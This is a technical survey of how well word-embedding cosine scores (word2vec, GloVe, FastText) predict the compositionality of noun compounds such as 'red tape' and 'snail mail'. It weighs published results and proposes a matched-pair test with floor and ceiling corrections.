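Most of the models misjudged the same phrases. In the Reddy list these included "silver bullet", which is opaque in both words, and "snail mail", which is opaque in one. BERT got "snail mail" exactly right, though its other predictions were poor. In the DiSCo list the misjudged phrases included "big fish", "heavy metal" and "red tape". The models also got two transparent phrases wrong, "mobile phone" and "floppy disk", perhaps because both are dated. So the phrases that motivate the cosine gap are among those it handles worst, even though its ranking is broadly right.

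Comparing each Ramisch compound with its paraphrases seemed to work much better. Averaging the cosines between the phrase and each of its paraphrases gave 0.67 for FastText and 0.74 for the better InferSent model, but only 0.50 for word2vec. However, the questionnaire asked people to reuse the compound's own words in their paraphrases if they could, which is easy for "insurance company" and hard for "wet blanket". So the score may partly measure how many words the paraphrases share with the compound, and that overlap depends on people having already understood the compound.

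Small changes in method noticeably changed the results. In *A Comparative Study of Embedding Models in Predicting the Compositionality* (2018), Nandakumar, Salehi and Baldwin got a sum score for word2vec of 0.68 on the Reddy compounds and 0.67 on the Ramisch ones, compared with 0.63 and 0.58 in the later run. In the 2018 run, they removed very common words from the text and looked for phrases to merge in only 1% of it. Differences of 0.05 between methods in this literature shouldn't carry much weight.

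### Three languages and 684 sets of vectors

Cordeiro and colleagues ran by far the largest version of the test. They built 228 sets of vectors for each of English, French and Portuguese from texts of 1.6 to 2.3 billion words, varying the model, the window, the number of dimensions and the treatment of inflected words. They again merged the phrases. Before adding two word vectors, they divided each by its length so that the longer one would not dominate the sum.

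For each language they used 180 compounds with human ratings. The English 180 are the Reddy and Ramisch lists together. The figures are Spearman correlations, for the best settings of each model:

| Compounds | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | Strongest PMI contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Reddy list | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| English, all 180 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
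| Portuguese | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The last column is for long vectors that keep only the contexts with the highest PMI for each word, which did slightly better than word2vec in French and Portuguese. Both languages inflect words more than English does, and replacing inflected forms with dictionary forms helped in both but not in English. Smaller corpora probably don't explain the lower scores, because accuracy stopped improving at about a billion words in every language.

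Choosing the settings that best fit the ratings makes any method look better than it is. To check for this, Cordeiro and colleagues kept the English settings fixed and tested them on 100 new compounds. Skip-gram again reached 0.73, so the English result is solid. The Portuguese result depended more on which compounds they used to pick the settings.

Skip-gram scored 0.81 here on the same 90 compounds for which Salehi and colleagues got 0.63 to 0.65. The Pearson correlation was also 0.81, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference. The new version used more noise words, a window of one word on each side, and a different text, a collection of British web pages called ukWaC. Reddy and colleagues also took their example sentences from ukWaC, and only accepted compounds that occurred in it at least 50 times. The ratings and the vectors were therefore based on the same uses of each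 phrase, which is fair as a test of meaning but probably gives higher scores than training on Wikipedia would.

Cordeiro and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ratings and PMI in any of the three languages. This agrees with the earlier finding that collocations and idioms are separate categories. The sum scores correlated weakly with PMI, at 0.13 to 0.28 for most kinds of vector, so they slightly reflect collocation strength as well as compositionality.

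### Lists with few idioms

The two English lists contain far more idioms than an ordinary list of phrases would. Results are much worse on a third list, of 1,042 compounds that four experts judged for conventionality and non-compositionality. *On the Compositionality Prediction of Noun Phrases using Poincaré Embeddings* (Jana, Puzyrev and colleagues, 2019) applied the same CBOW vectors to parts of all three lists. The sum score correlated with human judgments at 0.80 on the Reddy compounds, 0.70 on the combined English list and 0.34 on the expert list.

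Part of the drop comes from the ratings. Each expert answered yes or no, so the scores only run from 0 to 4 and many compounds are tied. The rest probably comes from the mix of phrases, since a balanced list has many pairs that are easy to separate, like "cloud nine" and "climate change".

In their earlier work on the expert list, Cordeiro and colleagues also checked the 100 compounds with the largest gaps, and 46 were non-compositional according to at least two experts. The F-scores in the same experiment imply that at most about 19% of the whole list met that standard, so the gap is much better than guessing. Log-likelihood, which uses only frequencies, had 9 such compounds in its top 100.

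Seven of the ten compounds with the largest gaps were idiomatic, including "think tank", "blood bath" and "brain drain". The other three were "carnival crowd", "background target" and "computer innovation", which no expert considered idiomatic. Each of these three occurs at most ten times in two billion words, too few for a reliable vector.

Jana and colleagues tried to fix such errors with information about categories. "Art school" and "school" are both educational institutions, while "hot dog" shares no useful category with "hot" or "dog". They extracted millions of these category relations from text, using patterns like "such as", and combined them with the sum score. This raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04, a modest gain for the added complexity.

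### What a correlation of 0.6 allows

A correlation of 0.6 is good enough to rank a list and too low to trust for one phrase. To put numbers on this, suppose that the ratings of 90 phrases are spread evenly, and that the cosine rises steadily with the rating apart from random noise of the same size everywhere. Then:

- If we pick two phrases at random, the cosine puts them in the right order about 71% of the time. Guessing would manage 50%.
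- If a program flags the 30 phrases with the largest gaps, about 19 of them belong to the most idiomatic third, 9 to the middle third and 2 to the most transparent third. It also misses 11 of the 30 real idioms.

At a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the German results, the cosine orders 60% of pairs correctly. About 14 of the 30 flagged phrases are in the most idiomatic third, compared with 10 expected by chance.

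A dictionary editor could use such a ranking to decide which phrases to look at first. A program that gave a separate token to every phrase above some threshold would make many mistakes, both including phrases it shouldn't and missing ones it should include, and it could easily miss "red tape".

Noise in the ratings limits how well any method can match them. One expert rated the 180 Portuguese compounds twice, a month apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.77. Cordeiro and colleagues treat this as a rough ceiling for Portuguese, and their best result of 0.60 is more than three-quarters of it.

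They also pooled the compounds of all three languages and split them into thirds by rating. The correlation was between 0.63 and 0.66 over all 540 compounds, but it fell sharply within each third:

| Vectors | All compounds | Most idiomatic third | Middle third | Most transparent third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| GloVe | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Strongest PMI contexts | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

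Any correlation shrinks when the range of ratings narrows, so the drop among idioms does not show that the method breaks down for them. Under the same simple assumptions as before, an overall correlation of 0.65 would fall to about 0.27 within each third, which is roughly what happened. Skip-gram's 0.16 is lower, so it does seem to be poor at distinguishing degrees of opacity. It can identify "ivory tower" as more idiomatic than "access road", but it is of little use for deciding whether "ivory tower" is more idiomatic than "melting pot".

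Cordeiro and colleagues also found that the scores matched the ratings better for compounds on which people agreed. For skip-gram, the correlation was 0.73 where raters agreed most and 0.43 where they agreed least. The researchers take this as a sign that some phrases are hard for both people and programs. However, raters agree most at the two ends of the scale, so the high-agreement compounds also have a wider spread of ratings, which alone would raise their correlation.

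### One sum or two cosines

The sum score and the word-by-word score are nearly the same thing. If both word vectors have length 1, the inner product of the phrase with their sum is just the two inner products added together, so

sum score = [cos(phrase, *w*₁) + cos(phrase, *w*₂)] / √(2 + 2 cos(*w*₁, *w*₂))

The numerator is twice the average of the two cosines, and the denominator depends only on how similar the two words are to each other. Suppose the phrase has a cosine of 0.4 with each word. If the words are unrelated, the sum score is 0.8/√2 = 0.57, and if their own cosine is 0.5, it is 0.8/√3 = 0.46. So the sum score is a little lower for phrases made of similar words, but otherwise it should agree with the average cosine. In the vectors of Cordeiro and colleagues, the two scores had a correlation of 0.97 or higher in every language.

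Those researchers also compared several other ways of combining the cosines. In a phrase like "snail mail", the head is the main noun, "mail", and the modifier is the word that describes it, "snail".

| Score | English | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two cosines | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean of the two cosines | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
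| Sum with the best weights for each phrase | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Modifier only | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Head only | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Using both words clearly works better than using either one alone. Choosing weights for each phrase, so that the sum comes as close as possible to the observed vector, made almost no difference overall. It helped with some transparent compounds such as "role model", which moved 95 places closer to its correct rank among the 540. But it moved the Portuguese for "broken heart" 128 places further away, because choosing weights this way always makes a phrase look more compositional, and people rate that phrase as an idiom.

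The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two cosines, so it is low if either cosine is low. Cordeiro and colleagues tried it because people seem to judge a phrase as idiomatic when even one of its words is non-literal. In "snail mail", for example, people rated "snail" 0.60 and "mail" 4.59 for literalness. The geometric mean of these ratings is 1.66, which is closer than their ordinary average of 2.60 to the 1.31 that people gave the whole phrase.

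A sum of vectors behaves differently. In the earlier rough estimate, a phrase with one literal word has a cosine of about 0.71 with the sum, which is closer to a perfect match than to no match. This may be why so many models misjudge "snail mail". With the PMI-based vectors, the geometric mean moved "snail mail" 157 places closer to its correct rank. But with skip-gram, the geometric mean pushed "end user", which people rate at 4.25, 370 places away from its correct rank, and it was worse than the sum overall in English.

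The main advantage of a separate cosine for each word is that it could show which word is idiomatic. For "night owl", a high cosine with "night" and a low one with "owl" would point to "owl". Averaging the two cosines loses this information. Nandakumar and colleagues and Cordeiro and colleagues used only the ratings for whole phrases, so neither study shows whether each word's cosine matches the ratings for that word, although such ratings exist.

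The weight α in the word-by-word score is not a reliable guide to this either. On the Reddy compounds, the best weight for the first word was 0.3 in the 2018 run and 0.6 in the 2019 run. Both times, the team chose the weight that best fitted the test ratings, which also gave the word-by-word score an unfair advantage over the sum. Even so, word2vec's sum score was slightly better on all three lists in 2019.

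### Recent tests and a problem with the ratings

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared static vectors, which are the same in every sentence, with contextual ones. In *Losing My Composure*, Jenkins, Schulz and colleagues (2026) studied how the compositionality of 26 English and 23 German compounds changed over time. They paid people to rate each compound in up to ten sentences from each of several decades, trained models on historical text and checked whether the models matched the ratings. Static vectors were competitive with contextual ones. They also describe a 2025 study by Filip Miletić and Sabine Schulte im Walde, in which word2vec classified compounds by compositionality as well as BERT-type models, or better.

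These results support the older ones, but they are weak evidence about idioms. Most of the 2026 compounds are transparent, such as "cherry tree" and "gold ring", because Jenkins and colleagues needed phrases that were common for decades. The raters also agreed poorly, and the researchers excluded 119 of the 541 English raters, whose ratings matched the others' no better than chance.

Joshi (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The 'aftermath' of compounds*, finding that BERT matched human ratings of transparency better than static GloVe vectors did, but BERT's correlations were only 0.23 and 0.10. Joshi also points out that BERT's scores are closer in range to the human ratings. This matters little, because rescaling GloVe's scores to the same range would not change their correlation with the ratings. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* found positive correlations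 between the sum score and transparency ratings for recent embedding models from Google and OpenAI.

Jenkins and colleagues also raise a doubt about the Reddy ratings, using "web site" as an example. Raters gave "web" 2.68 out of 5 for literalness, even though it began as a metaphor from spiders' webs. The definition they had read mentioned "web pages on the World Wide Web", so it isn't surprising that "web" seemed fairly literal. Bell and Schäfer had suggested in 2016 that the newer sense of the word was more familiar to the raters.

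Vectors have the same bias. In ukWaC, a collection of web pages, "web" nearly always refers to the internet, and "web site" had one of the highest sum scores of the 1,042 compounds, at 0.85. But two of the four experts called it non-compositional. They may have been thinking of a spider's web, in which case their ratings and the cosine were based on different senses of "web".

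## What else changes the cosine, and how to design a fair test

Skip-gram's best correlation on the 180 English compounds, 0.73, accounts for only about half of the variation in how the phrases rank. Disagreement between raters explains some of the rest. The text and the training method can also widen or narrow the cosine gap without any difference in meaning.

### Rare phrases have noisy vectors

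Tian and colleagues give two reasons why a composed vector can differ from an observed one. Bias is the distance that would remain in an infinitely large text. Sampling error comes from estimating contexts from a limited number of occurrences, and it affects phrases much more than words because most phrases are rare even in a large text. Their bound covers only the bias, while a measured distance includes both.

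A simple model shows how much sampling error can matter. Suppose that addition works perfectly for some phrase, so the composed vector equals the phrase's true vector. The observed vector is the true vector plus random noise at right angles to it, and the length of the noise falls with the square root of the number of occurrences. If the noise is as long as the true vector at 200 occurrences, the gaps are:

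| Occurrences | Length of noise | Cosine | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

At 200 occurrences, this fully transparent phrase has a gap of 0.29, the same as the earlier rough estimate for "spelling bee", which has one idiomatic word.

Real skip-gram vectors are also noisier for rare pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled pairs of words from Wikipedia and compared each inner product with its ideal value, PMI − log *k*. The errors were centred on zero, and their spread shrank as the pairs became more frequent. The team also solved 95% of analogies between common countries and their capitals, which appear together a median of about 3,400 times, but only 9% of those between countries and their currencies, where the median is 19. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since the team solved 50% of analogies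 between adjectives and adverbs, where the median is only 46.

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, isolated the effect of frequency by editing the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced every occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several made-up words, chosen at random. SQUAD_1 got about half of the occurrences, SQUAD_2 a quarter, SQUAD_3 an eighth and so on. The made-up words therefore had nearly the same contexts and ideally would have had the same vector, but the direction of their vectors changed steadily as frequency fell.

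Differences in frequency change the cosine systematically, unlike random noise. A phrase is always at least as rare as each of its words, so part of its gap may just reflect the difference in frequency. Wilson and Schakel used CBOW, though, and show the cosines only as colours in a chart, so the size of the effect for skip-gram is unknown.

They also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, at random through the text and divided its occurrences in the same way. The seventh version occurred about 19,000 times, yet its vector was almost at right angles to those of the rarer versions. VOID occurs near all kinds of words, so the program needs many more examples to learn its contexts. A minimum count that is safe for a phrase with a narrow range of contexts may therefore be too low for one with a wide range.

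### Skip-gram vectors lie in a narrow cone

Even unrelated words usually have a positive cosine, rather than the ideal value of 0, because the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words of Wikipedia text and compared 400 of them with the average vector. All 400 had a large positive inner product with it. The average inner product over all pairs of words is also positive, because it equals the squared length of the average vector.

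Mimno and Thompson trace the cone to negative sampling. Early in training all inner products are near zero, so the model gives every pair, real or noise, a probability of about 0.5. Its error is therefore the same size for the real neighbour and for each noise word. With five noise words per real neighbour, the push away from context vectors is five times as strong as the pull towards them. This drives the word vectors to one side and the context vectors to the other before the two forces balance.

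They checked this by varying the number of noise words from 1 to 15, with ten runs for each setting. The average inner product with the average vector increased with the number of noise words. GloVe, which has no noise words, did not produce the same cone.

A sum of two vectors lies even closer to the middle of the cone. If three unrelated words all have a cosine of 0.4 with one another, the sum of two of their vectors has a cosine of 0.8/√2.8 = 0.48 with the third. A phrase whose sum score is 0.5 might therefore be almost completely opaque. The number of noise words also affects the cone, so gaps from two models with different settings are not directly comparable.

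Centring the vectors, which means subtracting their average, removes much of the shared direction. When Mimno and Thompson did this, the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as before. The correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. So the shared direction does little harm when we rank pairs by cosine, but more when we read a single cosine as an amount of similarity.

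Word frequency could still distort a ranking that mixes rare and common phrases. After Mimno and Thompson scaled all vectors to the same length, the rarest and most common words were closest to the average vector, and words of moderate frequency were furthest from it.

### Word frequency changes the sum

The longer of two vectors has more influence on the direction of their sum. In the theory of Ethayarajh and colleagues, the squared length of a word's vector is proportional to

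log ρ − log p(*w*) − log *k*

where p(*w*) is the word's frequency and ρ is the chance that a word's neighbour is the same word again, which they assume to be equal for all words. Rarer words therefore have longer vectors, which is why the sum leans towards them.

With the invented frequencies for "red" (0.001) and "tape" (0.0001), ρ = 0.01 and *k* = 5, the formula gives 0.69 for "red" and 3.00 for "tape". The vector for "tape" is then about twice as long as the vector for "red". If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum has a cosine of 0.90 with "tape" and 0.43 with "red".

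This matters for phrases in which only one word is idiomatic. If the phrase vector points the same way as the literal word, the gap is 0.10 when the literal word is the rarer of the two and 0.57 when it is the more common one. If the two word vectors had equal lengths, the gap would be 0.29 in both cases.

Rarer words may not always have longer vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test their result about sums directly, because a sum is not a word in the text and has no counts. In Wilson and Schakel's experiment, where the made-up words shared the same contexts, the more frequent ones had longer vectors. Both findings can be true, because very common words such as "the" also occur in more varied contexts, and Wilson and Schakel found that random contexts shorten a vector. But then either word in a phrase could have the longer vector.

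A simple remedy is to divide each word vector by its length before adding, as Cordeiro and colleagues did. This removes the weighting by length, including any that was useful, so researchers should report whether they normalized the vectors.

### Phrases and words with more than one sense

Merging a phrase into a single token gives its literal and idiomatic uses the same vector. A "close shave" can be a narrow escape or a shave that cuts close to the skin. If the literal uses are common, they pull the observed vector towards the sum and narrow the gap.

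The best counts of how often phrases are used idiomatically and literally are for verbs with their objects, such as "hit the roof", which can mean to become furious or to strike a ceiling. Gharbieh, Bhavsar and Cook (2016), in *A Word Embedding Approach to Identifying Verb–Noun Idiomatic Combinations*, used a collection of human-labelled uses of 53 such expressions. For 25 of them, one use was dominant. The other 28 were more balanced, and about 62% of their uses were idiomatic.

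For example, suppose the composed vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the vector for the literal uses and 0.2 with the vector for the idiomatic uses, and that those two vectors are at right angles. The gap for the idiomatic uses alone is 0.8. If 62% of uses are idiomatic and the phrase's vector mixes the two in proportion, its cosine with the composed vector is (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.8) / √(0.62² + 0.38²) = 0.59, and the gap falls to 0.41.

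Idiomatic and literal uses of an expression do occur in different contexts. King and Cook (2018), in *Leveraging distributed representations and lexico-syntactic fixedness for token-level prediction of the idiomaticity*, represented each sentence by the average of its word2vec vectors and trained a classifier on labelled examples. It was correct 83% of the time on one half of the balanced expressions and 80% on the other. Both figures rose to 85% when the input also included whether the expression was in its usual form. This helps because idioms tend to keep a fixed form. For example, "see stars" can mean being dazed, but "see the stars" is nearly always literal.

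Classifiers like this need examples of each expression. Gharbieh and colleagues got 83% to 88% with a similar method, but only 69% on expressions missing from the training data. That score is not far above the 62% that comes from calling every use idiomatic.

Single words cause a related problem. A word with several senses has one averaged vector, which can make a transparent phrase look idiomatic. In "river bank", "bank" has an ordinary sense, but the word usually refers to money. Suppose that 90% of its vector comes from the financial sense and 10% from the river sense. Suppose also that "river" has a cosine of 0.5 with the river sense and 0 with the financial one, and that the phrase vector is the sum of "river" and the river sense. This literal phrase then has a gap of 0.31.

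### Judging a phrase in its sentence

One way to deal with mixed uses is to judge each occurrence separately. Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Compositionality*, do this without learning a vector for the phrase. Their method relies on the idea that a phrase used literally should be related to the other words in its sentence. It has four steps:

1. Take the vectors of the sentence's other content words, usually 10 to 20 of them, leaving out words such as "the" and "of".
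2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, to reduce them to about three directions. Together these directions span a small space, like a plane inside a room.
3. Build a vector for the phrase from its word vectors, and find the point in the small space that is closest to it. This point is the projection.
4. Compute the cosine between the phrase vector and its projection. If it is below a threshold, label the phrase idiomatic.

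For example, suppose the phrase vector is (2, 1, 2) and the context words span the plane in which the third number is zero. The phrase vector's projection is (2, 1, 0), and the cosine between the two is √5/3 ≈ 0.75. If the phrase vector were (2, 1, 0), the cosine would be 1.

"Cutting edge" is an example of how this should work. Its phrase vector lies close to the context space when the phrase appears near "sharp", "side" and "tool", and further away when it appears near "technology" and "productions".

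Gong and colleagues tested the method on 104 English and 64 Chinese phrases, each with a literal and an idiomatic context. Using averages to represent both the phrase and the context classified 80.3% of the English contexts and 78.1% of the Chinese ones correctly. Principal components raised this to 85.6% and 81.3%, or 11 more correct answers out of 208 in English and 4 more out of 128 in Chinese. Most of the success therefore comes from comparing a phrase with its sentence at all, and principal components add a little.

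To handle ambiguous words like "check" in "blank check", they also tried a model with two extra vectors per word, one for each of two senses, and kept the highest score. This raised the English result only to 86.1%.

The method can also test one word at a time. On the Reddy compounds, Gong and colleagues labelled a word idiomatic if people had rated it below 2.5 out of 5. They evaluated the method with the F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are idiomatic with the share of idiomatic words that it flags. The F-score was 84% for first words and 73% for second words, compared with 76% and 75% for an earlier method based on Wiktionary, an online dictionary.

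The method suits rare phrases because it only needs vectors for ordinary words, but it also needs enough context. In a related test on metaphors, accuracy on subject-verb-object phrases rose from 73% to 81% when Gong and colleagues replaced very short sentences with longer ones. They also used labelled examples to set the threshold and the number of directions.

For a test of addition, human readers should remove the literal uses before the phrase vector is trained, rather than this method. If the method were right 86% of the time for both kinds of use, it would raise the share of idiomatic uses from 62% to 91%. But it keeps the occurrences whose contexts are unlike the phrase's words, which would widen the gap even for a phrase with no idiomatic meaning.

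### A test with matched pairs

These problems suggest a test that compares each idiom with a literal phrase that has the same disadvantages, and then measures how low and how high the cosine could go. Here is one version:

1. **Choose the idioms.** Read about 50 occurrences of each candidate and drop those that are often literal.
2. **Find a literal partner for each.** It should share a word with the idiom, in the same position. "Red paint" is a partner for "red tape". A second partner, such as "sticky tape", can share the other word. Match the phrases as closely as possible on frequency and exclusivity, and the words that differ on frequency. Read a sample of the partner's uses as well.
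3. **Merge and split.** Replace each phrase with one of two tokens, such as "red_tape_A" and "red_tape_B", chosen at random.
4. **Train skip-gram** several times from different random starting points, and average the results.
5. **Measure the cosine** between the composed vector and each of the two phrase vectors, and average the two.
6. **Find the floor.** Replace "red" and "tape" with random words of similar frequency, add their vectors, and measure the cosine between that sum and the two phrase vectors. Repeat this for about 100 random pairs and take the average.
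7. **Find the ceiling** from the cosine between the vectors for "red_tape_A" and "red_tape_B".

Merging removes the phrase's occurrences from the counts for its words, but exclusivity still matters because it determines how many occurrences the words have left. In the Wikipedia counts given earlier, "Hong" would keep only 233 of its 2,438 occurrences, so its vector would be noisy too.

The split in step 3 works best if all the occurrences in a document go to the same token. Occurrences in the same document share a topic, so dividing them between the two tokens would make the vectors more alike than independent samples would.

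The ceiling needs one adjustment. Both halves are noisy, while the composed vector usually comes from many more occurrences and so has much less noise. If a half consists of the true vector *x* plus noise *e*, its cosine with the true vector is |*x*| / √(|*x*|² + |*e*|²), and the cosine between two such halves is the square of that. So the highest cosine a composed vector could reach is about the square root of the cosine between the halves. The corrected cosine is then

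(cosine − floor) / (√(cosine between halves) − floor)

It is 0 if the composed vector is no better than a random one, and about 1 if the composed vector is as good as the noise allows. The corrected gap is one minus this value.

The final step is to compare the corrected gaps within each pair. If a sum combines the contexts of both words, most idioms should have a larger gap than their partners. If only frequency and exclusivity matter, the idiom should have the larger gap in about half the pairs. In that case, the idiom would have the larger gap in 22 or more of 30 pairs less than 1% of the time.

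### A worked example

An exact match is often impossible, since few literal phrases with "red" may be as common as the idiom. Suppose that "red paint" is 16 times rarer than "red tape" and that the test gives these results, all invented:

| | "red tape" | "red paint" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of each half | 2,000 | 125 |
| Cosine with composed vector | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Raw gap | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Floor | 0.25 | 0.28 |
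| Cosine between halves | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Ceiling (square root) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Corrected gap | 0.70 | 0.47 |

By the corrected gaps, "red tape" is clearly more idiomatic than "red paint", although the raw gaps make them look equally idiomatic. The vector for "red paint" is so noisy that even a perfect composed vector would have a cosine of only 0.60 with it, and the actual sum's cosine is more than halfway from the floor to that ceiling. For "red tape", the ceiling is 0.95, and the sum's cosine is less than a third of the way up from the floor.

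Correcting for the floor alone would not be enough, because with a ceiling of 1 for both phrases, the gaps would be 0.72 for "red tape" and 0.76 for "red paint", and the literal phrase would still look slightly more idiomatic. The correction would have mattered less if the phrases had been better matched. If "red paint" had been as common as "red tape", with the same floor and ceiling, its raw gap would have been about 0.38.

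The correction does not remove every difference. The systematic change in direction that Wilson and Schakel found affects both halves equally, so it doesn't lower the ceiling. Only matching on frequency can control for it. Ambiguous words also remain a problem, so "river bank" would still have a large corrected gap.

### Controls in published studies

Published studies use parts of this design, but seldom apply them to the gap itself. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) has the best example of a floor. For each of 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, they chose five random two-word replacements of similar frequency, such as "supermarket city" for "police car". Their Scaled Similarity is (similarity − random) / (1 − random), which is the formula above with the ceiling fixed at 1.

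Raw cosines can be misleading. When He and colleagues compared whole sentences before and after replacing a compound, the cosine similarity was high even when the replacement was random nonsense. The English sentences averaged 23 words, so more than 91% of the words stayed the same.

They then compared only the compounds with their replacements. After correction for the floor, the similarity between a compound and its synonym should not depend on how idiomatic the compound is, because "brain" is as good a synonym for "grey matter" as "financial assistance" is for "economic aid". In word2vec, however, the corrected similarity correlated at 0.61 with human ratings of compositionality, so idioms matched their synonyms less well. The raw cosine between "grey matter" and "brain" was only 0.27.

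This is good evidence that addition represents idioms badly, but it comes from the neighbour test. He and colleagues represented every compound by the average of its word vectors instead of learning a separate vector for it.

Socolof, Cheung and colleagues (2021) give the closest published example of matched pairs in *Characterizing Idioms*. They took phrases from published lists of idioms, including "red tape" and "hot dog", and collected sentences from the British National Corpus containing literal phrases of the same grammatical type. One set of matches kept the idiom's main word, as in "special grape" for "sour grapes", and the other kept the dependent word.

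They used the BERT language model to measure how far each phrase's words were from their usual meanings, and a version of PMI to measure how strongly the words were associated. Across idioms and matched phrases together, the two measures had a correlation of −0.04. This supports matching phrases on association strength while varying how far their words are from their usual meanings.

Socolof and colleagues wanted to measure differences in association, so they didn't match their phrases on association or frequency. Their idioms scored 2.25 bits higher on association than the matched phrases, nearly a fivefold difference. The number of sentences per phrase ranged from 1 for "word salad" to 2,287 for "up and down".

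Their study also shows the value of reading the partner's uses. The verb in "spill the beans" looked surprisingly literal, but about half of the matching sentences contained another idiom, "spill one's guts." The researchers left "spill the beans" out of their analysis of human ratings.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) also pairs idioms with non-idiomatic expressions and checks whether compositionality scores depend on frequency and length. The language models' scores were strongly related to phrase length, but human ratings were not. Length is not a problem for two-word phrases, but the result shows that a score can track something other than meaning.

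*Domain and Function* (2013) uses dictionary definitions to estimate the share of idioms among its test phrases, rather than assuming that idioms explain why composed vectors do worse than vectors learned for whole phrases. If the definition of a phrase contains one of its words, as the definition of "dog house" contains "dog", the phrase is probably at least partly compositional. In 444 of the 1,500 test questions, the definition contained neither word. This is only a rough estimate, because a definition can describe a transparent phrase without reusing its words.

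The choice of comparison phrases can also decide the result. *Human Associations Help to Detect Conventionalized Multiword Expressions* (2017) trained word2vec on 450 million words of Russian news and used the sum score to separate fixed phrases listed in a thesaurus from ordinary ones. The mean average precision was 0.39, where 1 means that all the thesaurus phrases rank first. Many fixed phrases are transparent, and there is no reason for those to have a large gap, so the low precision need not be a weakness of word vectors, as the paper took it to be.

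The ceiling is the least common control. Wilson and Schakel come closest. They divide one word's occurrences among several tokens and compare the tokens' vectors, but they use single words and deliberately make the tokens unequal in frequency. Neither Socolof and colleagues nor He and colleagues have an equivalent. Without a ceiling, a large gap for a rare idiom could come from its meaning or from having too few examples.

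## How FastText's character sequences affect the comparison

With FastText, spelling can also narrow the cosine gap, because "red_tape" contains many of the same character sequences as "red" and "tape".

### Vectors from pieces of words

Skip-gram learns a separate vector for every written form of a word. That works badly for languages such as French and Spanish, where most verbs have more than forty forms, many of them rare. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues extended skip-gram in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016) so that similar-looking forms share part of their vectors.

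FastText first adds a mark to each end of the word, so "tape" becomes "‹tape›". Then it lists every run of three to six characters:

- three: "‹ta", "tap", "ape", "pe›"
- four: "‹tap", "tape", "ape›"
- five: "‹tape", "tape›"
- six: "‹tape›"

Each of these ten character sequences has its own vector, as does the whole word, and the vector for "tape" is the sum of all eleven. (The released library takes their average, which changes the vector's length but not its direction.) "Tapes" contains six of the same ten sequences, so it gets a reasonable vector even if it is rare. The marks distinguish a whole word, such as "‹her›", from the same letters inside another word, such as the "her" in "where".

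To save memory, FastText assigns the sequences to 2 million slots, and sequences that land in the same slot share a vector.

### The pieces that a phrase shares with its words

The token "red_tape" has 26 character sequences. Three of them also occur in "red" ("‹re", "red" and "‹red") and six in "tape" ("tap", "ape", "pe›", "tape", "ape›" and "tape›"). Counting the vector for the whole token, 27 vectors make up the phrase's vector, and nine of them, or a third, also go into the sum of "red" and "tape", whatever the phrase means.

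For a rough idea of the effect, suppose that all the ingredients have the same length and are at right angles to one another. "Red" has 7 ingredients and "tape" has 11, so the sum has 18. The cosine between the sum and the phrase is then 9/√(18 × 27) = 0.41, although nothing about the phrase's meaning went into the calculation. The same calculation for other phrases gives:

| Merged phrase | Shared sequences, 3–6 characters | Cosine from spelling alone | Shared sequences, exactly 5 characters |
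|---|---|---|---|
| hot_dog | 6 of 22 | 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| red_tape | 9 of 26 | 0.41 | 1 of 6 |
| silver_bullet | 28 of 46 | 0.66 | 6 of 11 |
| swimming_pool | 28 of 46 | 0.66 | 6 of 11 |
| insurance_company | 44 of 62 | 0.75 | 10 of 15 |

Longer words share more character sequences, so the amount by which spelling raises a phrase's cosine depends on word length. "Silver bullet" and "swimming pool" get the same increase, although people rated the first as highly idiomatic and the second as almost fully literal. Because the increase varies with length, it can change the ranking of phrases, whereas a uniform increase would only shrink the gaps between them.

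Training can undo some of this. Of the 27 vectors FastText adds together for "red_tape", 18 are used for neither "red" nor "tape", and training can adjust them until the sum fits the phrase's neighbours. Training needs examples of the phrase to do this, so spelling should matter most for rare phrases. Bojanowski and colleagues' results for single words are consistent with this. FastText's correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.71 on a test with common English words, against 0.72 for skip-gram, and 0.47 on a test with rare words, against 0.43.

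Shared ingredients also partly undo the effect of merging phrases. With word2vec, merging removes the phrase's contexts from the vectors for "red" and "tape". In FastText, a training step on "red_tape" near "bureaucracy" changes all 27 of the phrase's ingredients by the same vector *d*. This moves the phrase by 27*d*, but also moves "tape" by 6*d* and "red" by 3*d*. When "tape" occurs near "adhesive", "tape" moves by 11*d* and "red_tape" by 6*d*. In the invented figures, "tape" occurs 99 times outside the phrase for every time inside it, so these steps repeatedly move the phrase's vector towards the sticky-tape sense.

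### Compounds written as one word

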